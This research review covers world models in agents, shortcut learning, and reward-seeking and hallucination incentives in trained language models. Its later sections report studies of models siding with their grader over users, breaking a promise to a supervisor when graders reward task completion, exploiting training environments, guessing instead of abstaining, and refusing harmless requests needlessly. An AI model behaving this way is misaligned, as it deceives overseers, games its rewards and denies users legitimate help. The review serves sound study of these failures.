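With 20 states and 5 actions, specifying the policy takes about 46 bits, while recording every transition probability to the nearest tenth would take more than 2,000 bits. The policy gives the best action in each state, which rules out most environments but does not determine the individual probabilities.

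A one-step agent can also reveal probabilities if it has something to compare them with. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), an agent chooses between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. An optimal agent bets on the event when it is more likely than the lottery win, so changing the lottery's odds reveals how likely the event is. In the door example, the number k serves as the comparison. The important difference therefore seems to be whether an agent's goals require it to know how large a probability is, and long sequences are just one way to create that requirement.

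The lottery method is precise only when the agent is close to optimal. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi's upper limit on the average squared error is 2δ + 1/400, where δ is now the average shortfall. The typical error is therefore at most 0.05 for an optimal agent, but an average shortfall of 2% raises that maximum to about 0.21.

### A test on agents that break the assumptions

Real agents often do well at most goals and fail completely at some, in which case δ is 1 and the 2025 theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, after training them on 500 to 10,000 random steps. The agents failed completely at some goals at every level of training and every goal depth tested, but at many depths they fell only slightly short on average.

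The procedure still worked. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of training and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with 500, presumably because they had learned so little.

After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. An estimate of a 20% probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. Most of the remaining error therefore probably came from the agents' limited experience, and the procedure recovered nearly everything they had learned.

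However, these agents were designed to learn an explicit world model from their training steps and use it to plan. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, even when the agent fails at some goals, but it provides no evidence that systems trained without an explicit model acquire one.

To apply the theorem to a particular system, one must also show that the system is competent across the required goals. A high benchmark score is not enough, because the benchmark may cover few of them. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural, and few people would ask a robot to make a door open at most three times in ten. A tester could set the agent exactly those goals, but could also learn how often the button opens the door by watching the agent press it and counting. The procedure is therefore most useful when there are other grounds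 for believing that an agent is competent.

### Information that an agent contains but may not use

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A machine could consist entirely of a table listing the right first move for each goal. For the door, it would list "right lever" for k up to 2 and "left lever" from 3 upwards. An observer could work out from the table that the door opens about 30% of the time, but the table doesn't contain that figure. The machine could not answer a question about whether the button was worth pressing, although a system that stored the figure explicitly could.

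The proof needs only a small fraction of the possible goals, so a real system could store its answers in a table. For the environment in the experiment, with 100 attempts at each transition, a table of about 200,000 first moves would be enough, and any phone could store it. A table covering every possible goal, however, would soon be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows so quickly with depth. A system that handles them all must work out its answers from something more compact, which is a good reason to suspect that a very general agent has some kind of reusable model.

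Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. A model-free agent learns to act without building an explicit model of its environment. Their theorem supports this conclusion if it means that every general agent must contain the information such a model would hold. But developers could still train an agent without an explicit model, and the information could end up in its policy in a form that nobody designed.

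An agent may also know more than its choices reveal. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, it will fail at many goals, and an observer who sees only its choices may recover little of the model. Researchers who examine its internal activity might find more, and should find at least as much, since that activity determines its choices.

In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe many agents built on language models as largely reactive. Such an agent may, for instance, choose a link without modelling how the pages will change. Li and colleagues also review explicit world models, which predict in text what a click or a command will do, so that a person or another program can check the prediction. One study they cite found that, in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, these models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time. *Affordances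 Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) explores partial models, on the grounds that language models are limited as full world models. A reactive agent could still contain recoverable information about its environment, but that information would be harder to inspect than a prediction written in text.

### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two levers would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent without knowing anything about the door. The columns for δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 in the table therefore apply only to agents that never randomise.

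Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. With ten presses, the original choice of tasks covers all 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. Cifuentes's version compares just two sequences, such as the door opening once and the door staying shut several times in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, an optimal agent prefers three failures (34%) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (24%). From these two choices, an observer can infer that the door opens between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time. For agents that do not randomise, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

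Cifuentes proved that the theorem holds even if the agent cannot see which state it is in. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach every state, so on these goals it needs knowledge only for its first move, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. The goals also refer to the true states of the world, so the agent can succeed without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might also fail if slow agents were penalised, because random wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

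Nayebi takes a different approach to hidden states and asks what an agent has to remember. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the agent reached them by different routes. The door ahead is open 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other, and the agent has to bet on whether it is open. If its memory does not distinguish the corridors, it must bet the same way in both. The wrong bet wins 10% of the time instead of 90%, a shortfall of 8/9 relative to the best bet. The average shortfall over the two corridors is therefore 4/9, however the agent bets. If such pairs make up a tenth of its tests, they alone add more than four percentage points to its average shortfall.

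This resembles Dalla Riva's result that merging two states hurts performance when some task distinguishes them. In both results, the size of the difference matters. If the chances were 55% and 45%, the average shortfall from merging the corridors would be only 9%. An agent can therefore score well while confusing many situations that differ only slightly. Nayebi compares memory that tracks such hidden conditions to simple emotions, but the theorem requires only that the agent's memory differ wherever the best bet clearly differs.

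An agent can succeed at every goal in the 2025 theorem and still lack some knowledge of its environment. Suppose each state records whether it is raining and whether the grass is wet. The agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination is to follow the last, even if it doesn't know whether rain wets the grass. But it would need to know that to cope with someone using a hose. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

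These goals also do not reveal what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in a particular case. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Nayebi proves that even a perfect model of what each action does cannot generally settle such questions. An agent that only has to choose treatments to maximise the recovery rate has no reason to distinguish the two cases.

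## Shortcuts and partial models found in trained systems, 2020 to 2026

The theorems on general agents describe what a system must contain if it succeeds at enough goals. Only experiments can show whether training produces such systems, and the early results were discouraging. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, collected examples of shortcuts, which are rules that succeed in training by using a feature that does not matter to the task in general. Some image classifiers recognised cows in pastures but missed them on beaches, because they relied partly on the grass. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital took the picture, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others.

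Reward training can produce shortcuts too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it afterwards, the agents often ran past it to the end, still jumping skilfully over obstacles. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so the rewards did not favour learning one rule over the other. Agents missed the coin much less often if it had been somewhere else in even a few per cent of the training levels.

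Researchers have since looked more closely at trained systems and found accurate models of some things, patchy models of others, and shortcuts that appear only under certain conditions.

### Do good predictors contain the right model?

The most encouraging evidence comes from board games. In 2022, Kenneth Li and co-workers trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet only about one in 10,000 of its predictions was an illegal move. They then trained a probe, a small separate program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to identify the state of each square. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when they used the same method on an untrained network.

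A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and co-workers altered the internal activity to make the probe read a disc as having changed colour. The network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it used the board state to choose them. In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-workers found that a simpler probe also works if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This encoding suits the network's task better because the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

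Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a probe can read the current state from a network whose world model is poor. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a probe could identify the car's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent, since cars at the same intersection with the same destination have the same possible continuations. A network trained on shortest routes passed only about 10% of the time. The street map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

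These gaps mattered once a journey went off course. When the experimenters replaced about one turn in a hundred with a different legal turn, the share of journeys this network completed fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random wandering did much better. It also passed the equivalence test about half the time, probably because its training data included far more of the ways a car can reach and leave an intersection.

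The network's information about the streets seems to have been tied to the routes common in its training data. Some of the odd maps could have another explanation, since a network trained on shortest routes may give a legal turn a low probability because the turn is a poor choice, not because the network lacks the street. That does not explain the failed journeys, where any legal route to the destination would have been enough.

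Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted later positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. The search returned a different formula for each sample of solar systems, each one complicated and making no physical sense, rather than Newton's law of gravitation.

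But predicting positions does not require knowing the force. Suppose a planet moves around its sun in a circle, turning through the same angle θ at every time step. Each of its coordinates, measured from the sun, then obeys

next position = 2·cos θ × (current position) − (previous position).

The formula contains neither mass nor force. Two planets of different masses can follow the same path around a much heavier sun, although the sun pulls harder on the heavier planet. Training a network only on paths therefore doesn't reward it for distinguishing them. In Dalla Riva's terms, their task distance is zero. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that when a network reconstructed an Othello board wrongly, the wrong board often allowed the same next moves as the right one.

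These networks can therefore be accurate at the task they learned and still lack what another task needs. They did not learn the wrong thing for their task, but the practical warning still holds, because an orbit predictor's excellent record with orbits does not show that it can be used to calculate forces.

### Two studies of agents trained by reward

The networks in those experiments learned to predict sequences. Two studies from September 2026 instead examined language models further trained by reward to act as agents. Both found that higher scores can have misleading causes.

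Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run short programs, and it earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to one kind of question. For example, they put a label resembling a web-index reference in front of every factual question. They then put the same label in front of maths problems, where a search is no use.

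The agent searched anyway. On school maths problems, this label raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the label and 84.4% without) because the agent could ignore what it found and still solve the problem. A developer who checked only the answers would probably not have noticed the extra searches.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably a cue indicated that a question was factual. The cue was an instruction to put the final answer between two tags.

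| Cued training examples that were factual questions | Extra searches, harder maths | Extra searches, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely vanishes somewhere between 80% and 70%. The experiment used one cue and one training run at each level, so 80% may not be a general threshold. Yang and colleagues leave open whether it holds for other cues or longer training.

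Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming to maths problems in the same way, but these cues produced almost no needless programs on factual questions. The agent had improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, so they suggest that a shortcut forms only around a tool that the agent has learned to use well. This explanation is plausible, but the study had only one well-learned tool and one poorly learned one. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When they attached the programming cues to factual questions instead, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The model had probably met web references alongside searches long before this training, so the link between the two may have been easier to strengthen.

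The remedy was to score the agent's decisions to use tools as well as its answers. A second language model judged whether each tool use was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. Needless searches then fell almost to zero, with no loss of accuracy on the maths problems. Yang and colleagues report these results only for maths, where searches are almost never needed, so the results do not show how well the agent still searched when it needed to. The remedy also requires a judge that can recognise unnecessary searches, and recognising them may be harder in less artificial tasks.

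The second study tested a method meant to give agents better world models. Several groups had rewarded agents for predicting what they would observe after an action, and the agents then did better at their tasks. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better predictions caused the improvement. They trained one copy of a model to predict the true next observation, trained another to predict an observation from some other situation, and gave a third rewards as if by coin toss. The table gives the results for household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld, where the agent chose from a list of possible actions.

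| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| Match with the true observation | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Match with an unrelated observation | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin toss | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Agents trained on unrelated observations became much worse at predicting but still did nearly as well as those trained on accurate observations. One agent reasoned that a microwave would not heat an apple, considered the stove, and then used the microwave successfully. In single attempts, the coin-toss agents gained about three-quarters as much as the accurately trained agents. When the agents had to write their own actions without a list, the accurately trained agents solved fewer tasks in 64 attempts than either other group.

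Training with random rewards also helped on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Given 64 attempts per task, the agent solved 70 of the 201 tasks at least once without this training and 80 with it, a reported relative gain of 14.3%.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from better habits. In the household tasks with a list, the untrained agent failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps, compared with 20% for the coin-toss agent. The trained agents also considered more alternatives and were less likely to get stuck repeating themselves. Che and colleagues do not fully explain why random rewards have this effect. Earlier research on maths found that random rewards help some families of models much more than others. Qwen, the family used here, was among those that benefited most, so the result may not carry over to other models.

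It also does not show that accurate models are useless. Training on true observations gave the highest success rate in single attempts when the agent had a list. Che and colleagues also cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which training a network to predict the cube's state made that state easier to read from the network's internal activity. The more readable the state became, the more the network gained from later reward training. Accuracy may matter more with a cube, where one wrong belief about its state can spoil a whole sequence of moves, than in a household task, where an agent can often try something and see what happens.

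Reward alone can also produce useful internal models. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to forage in computer-generated arenas without giving them an explicit model of the arena. The agents developed a memory for patches of food, and their activity showed signs of planning ahead. This memory was useful because an agent that forgot where it had found food would have to search again.

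### Does scarce data still favour simple rules?

Gigerenzer argued for heuristics because a flexible model fits the accidents of a small sample. Modern networks can have billions of parameters, often more than enough to fit every training example exactly, yet making them larger frequently lowers their error on new cases. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern now called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again.

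Regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 30 observations, as in the example of London's temperatures, and p cues that vary independently of one another. With more than 30 weights, infinitely many combinations fit the sample perfectly. Suppose the method then picks the one with the smallest weights, as some simple kinds of training do. If the noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error that comes from fitting this noise is

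p/(29 − p) when p is below 29, and 30/(p − 31) when p is above 31.

| Number of weights | Error from fitting noise |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 2.2 |
| 28 | 28 |
| 32 | 30 |
| 60 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 0.11 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 |

With 28 weights, regression has almost no freedom in how it fits the data, so it can fit the noise only by giving weights extreme values. With 3,000, it can spread the noise over many small weights, so the noise hardly affects the next prediction. But the method also spreads out the real pattern. With 300 equally prominent cues, it recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight, and the lost signal becomes statistical bias. A very large model therefore predicts well only if its design or earlier training makes the useful patterns more prominent than the rest.

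This preference for small weights works much like the prior in Parpart and colleagues' account of heuristics. Scarce data still favours simple rules, but a large network can follow a simple rule too, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how simple its behaviour is. Which rules are simple for a network also depends on what it has already learned, which may be why the web label had so much more effect than the programming cues.

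Large datasets do not necessarily solve the problem, because they can contain very few examples that distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. A million levels with the coin always at the right-hand end contain no such examples, while a thousand levels with the coin elsewhere in 2% of them contain twenty. "Run to the end" is also simpler than the intended rule, because an agent can follow it without recognising coins. Enormous networks have weakened the old argument that a small sample calls for a small model, but they can have as little relevant evidence as an animal that has tasted four berries.

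### Does variety remove shortcuts?

If the trouble is a lack of examples that separate two rules, varying the training should help, and the experiments mostly support this. Moving the coin in some levels helped, training on random journeys gave a better street map than training on shortest routes, and the needless searches largely stopped when the cue became less reliable. These results agree with the work on perception, in which animals needed more distinctions when their tasks differed more.

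Variety can only remove a shortcut that fails in some of the training environments, however. One that works in all of them may become more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-workers at several organisations, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reward training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One of these is reward-seeking, in which a model forms a view of what its grader will reward and acts on that view. (The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a program that runs tests or another model.)

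Suppose, for example, a behaviour doubles in frequency for every 100 training steps on which it earns a reward, and training lasts 1,000 steps. A local rule works in only one environment, so it gains only from the steps spent there, while a general strategy gains from every step. The local rule starts out 100 times as common as the general strategy.

| Number of environments | Growth of each local rule | Growth of the general strategy | General strategy relative to a local rule at the end |
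|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 times | 1,024 times | 0.01 |
| 2 | 32 times | 1,024 times | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4 times | 1,024 times | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2 times | 1,024 times | 5.1 |

The general strategy overtakes the local rule with ten environments, but not with one. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could likewise dominate after training even if it was rare at first, provided the training was diverse enough.

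Doing the task as the developer intended is also a general strategy, and varied environments favour it as much as they favour predicting the grader's verdict. But if the grader rewards the wrong answer in 2% of cases, a model that correctly predicts the verdict earns more in those cases than one that does what the developer wanted. Adding environments with the same flaw would widen the gap. Correcting the grader removes this advantage, but the two strategies then earn the same rewards, so training on those rewards doesn't favour either one.

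### An accurate model of the grader

The coin agent seems not to have learned that the coin was the source of its reward. A reward-seeking system, by contrast, may have learned more than its developers intended. Its score depends on the grader in every training environment, whereas knowledge of chess or web pages helps only in some. If selection preserves the distinctions that many tasks need, training should strongly favour accurate information about graders. The system might then have a good model of the grader but use it for the wrong purpose.

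*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader when the same behaviour satisfies both, so the researchers had to create a conflict between the two.

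They did this by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which graders prefer one programming style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The styles were equally good, such as single or double quotation marks around text. If the first copy used its graders' supposed style more often than the second copy did, the model was following the grader's preference over the user's. The documents had to include users' differing preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

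Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average over 14 programming tests. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the choices changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were just more responsive to whatever they had read. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please users, graders or company leaders. On one set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified the favoured party each time.

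*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test in which two copies of a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish their task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
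|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it read the invented documents. The late version may therefore have behaved all along as though graders mainly rewarded finished tasks, which is a reasonable guess about a training run designed to improve capabilities.

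These experiments measure how far behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader. They do not directly measure whether the model's original beliefs were accurate, and the beliefs the researchers instilled were false. Some evidence comes from the internals of another model, Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that this model internally distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder, and that the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that the representation was accurate enough to be useful.

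The trend may not be general. In o3, the size of the increase varied from test to test. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the increase by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reward training, and did not find it. Because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, including their training, this does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any reward training makes a model side with its grader.

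A model's behaviour also doesn't reveal its motive with certainty, as with the men who approached women in error management theory. A model may seek a high score for its own sake or to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. Two models with different motivations could act alike throughout training and differ only when no grader was present.

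Graders can also learn shortcuts. Many are reward models, networks trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that such models often respond to length, formatting and stock phrases. On the hardest comparisons in one benchmark, a standard reward model chose the better answer only 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

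To reduce the grader's reliance on surface features, Liu and colleagues rewrote the preferred answer in each training pair without those features, keeping its content, and measured how much its score changed. They then gave pairs with large changes less weight in training. This raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons to 50.0%, still no better than chance, and from 49.8% to 54.4% in a model twice the size. Calculating the scores only once, before training, made the results worse than no correction. A language model that accurately predicted such a grader would learn to write whatever the grader overrates, however well it could tell which answer was better.

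## Uneven rewards and what language models say they believe, 2023 to 2026

A language model can learn to bluff even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for the plausible falsehoods that models produce.

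Now suppose that a wrong answer loses w points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)·w on average, which is better than nothing when

p > w/(1 + w).

This is the action threshold of the smoke-detector principle, with a wrong answer as the false alarm. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50% when w is 1, 75% when w is 3 and 90% when w is 9.

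### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading causes hallucinations to persist. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth rates answers out of ten, and its grading instructions may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and which models to release, so they tend to favour a model that guesses over one that admits ignorance.

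The other half of the argument is about where the falsehoods come from. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Suppose the training text gives many people's birthdays, some of them only once. A model that imitates this text will state obscure people's birthdays about as often as the text does, including birthdays it has never seen. Nearly all of its statements about unseen birthdays will be wrong, because nothing else about a person reveals the date.

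The 2025 paper extends this to questions and to answers of "I don't know". For birthdays, the share of false responses is almost certainly at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and δ measures one way in which the model's probabilities differ from those of the text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. A model can escape the limit by saying "I don't know" much more often than the text does, which makes δ large. Later training could teach it to do so, but the benchmarks discourage this.

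A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
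| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the question did not mention the scoring, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. It would lose this lead if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.08 points. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only six percentage points, so it was probably right on about one in ten of the extra questions. The model evidently had some information about which questions it was likely to get wrong, but a score based only on accuracy gave it no credit for leaving them unanswered.

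Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the answers conflicted. This reduced errors in all four, but it lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy, even though it raised that model's score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted for each wrong answer.

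### Would better grading be enough?

This is good evidence that common benchmarks favour guessing, but not that they are the main reason models guess. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the original work as "entirely theoretical". The later experiments show which methods a given score would favour, but none tested whether changing the benchmarks would make the next generation of models guess less.

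*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees about the benchmarks but adds that training on human preferences can also reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues accept that some errors come from false training text or from a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spelled the word out letter by letter correctly counted one. A penalty for wrong answers might have led DeepSeek-V3 to decline the question, but would not have improved its counting.

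Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this on 11 leading models, with questions from school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. The penalty ranged from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At the higher penalties, they would have scored better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

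The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty rose, perhaps because the questions were about obscure facts, but they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Telling a model the penalty is therefore not enough at present. This does not refute the proposal, which is meant to change what developers select for, and a test that current models fail gives developers something to improve. A more serious difficulty, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely say how much a mistake would matter to them. A model that abstains only when a question states the penalty could go on guessing when unsure in ordinary use.

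### Needless refusals

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward instead. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points. They used different penalties to train separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition maths problems.

| Penalty during training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
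| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first increase removed about five wrong answers for every right one lost. The increase from 1 to 10 removed few further wrong answers and lost about seven right ones for each. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but for someone checking their homework, most of the extra refusals would be needless.

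Too heavy a penalty for wrong answers can stop a model from answering at all. In an experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 10 at one point declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but later declined only about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining everything. The threshold at that penalty is 95%, which a model that has learned to solve easy puzzles should reach on at least some of them. The model probably stopped answering before it had become good at the puzzles, and then earned no more rewards to learn from. An animal that avoids a food for life after one bad meal similarly gets no further chance to learn whether that food is safe.

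Whether a model's refusals are needless depends on how often it would have been right and how bad a wrong answer would have been, so a high refusal rate does not by itself show that they are. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of its factual questions, but would probably have got only about a tenth of the ones it declined right. Refusals of harmless requests on safety grounds could arise in a similar way, if training penalises one dangerous answer much more than many unhelpful ones.

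Developers can also reward a model directly for saying "I don't know". Giving w/(1 + w) points for that response and none for a wrong answer creates the same confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of w for a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards of this kind can cut wrong answers substantially without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

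### What reward training does to stated confidence

Guessing and refusing to answer are actions, and McKay and Efferson pointed out that people's actions can be skewed even when their beliefs are perfectly accurate. Similarly, a model that guesses instead of refusing may still estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. Researchers have tried to test this by measuring calibration.

Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) assigned to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right, but they matched less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots of this result as evidence that later training can undo the calibration a model gets from predicting text.

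Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on the confidence a model states in words. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of right answers in each group.

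| Reward during training | Right, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Right, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reward training made calibration worse on the other tasks but reduced the calibration error on the trained task. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37. The trained model's stated confidence also did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It therefore seems to have claimed near-certainty almost everywhere, and its error fell on the trained task because its accuracy rose.

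The remedy in the last row uses a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting earns the best expected score. The model states a confidence q along with its answer. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by stating its actual chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%. Under the ordinary reward, it would earn 0.6 on average whatever confidence it stated.

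The reward has to score both the answer and the stated confidence. If it scored only the confidence, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% and get a perfect score. Some other proper scoring rules would still encourage this even with a point for a right answer. One common rule deducts the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model with a 50% chance of being right that honestly stated 50% would then average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose, state 0% and earn 0. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using a rule whose penalty never exceeds one point.

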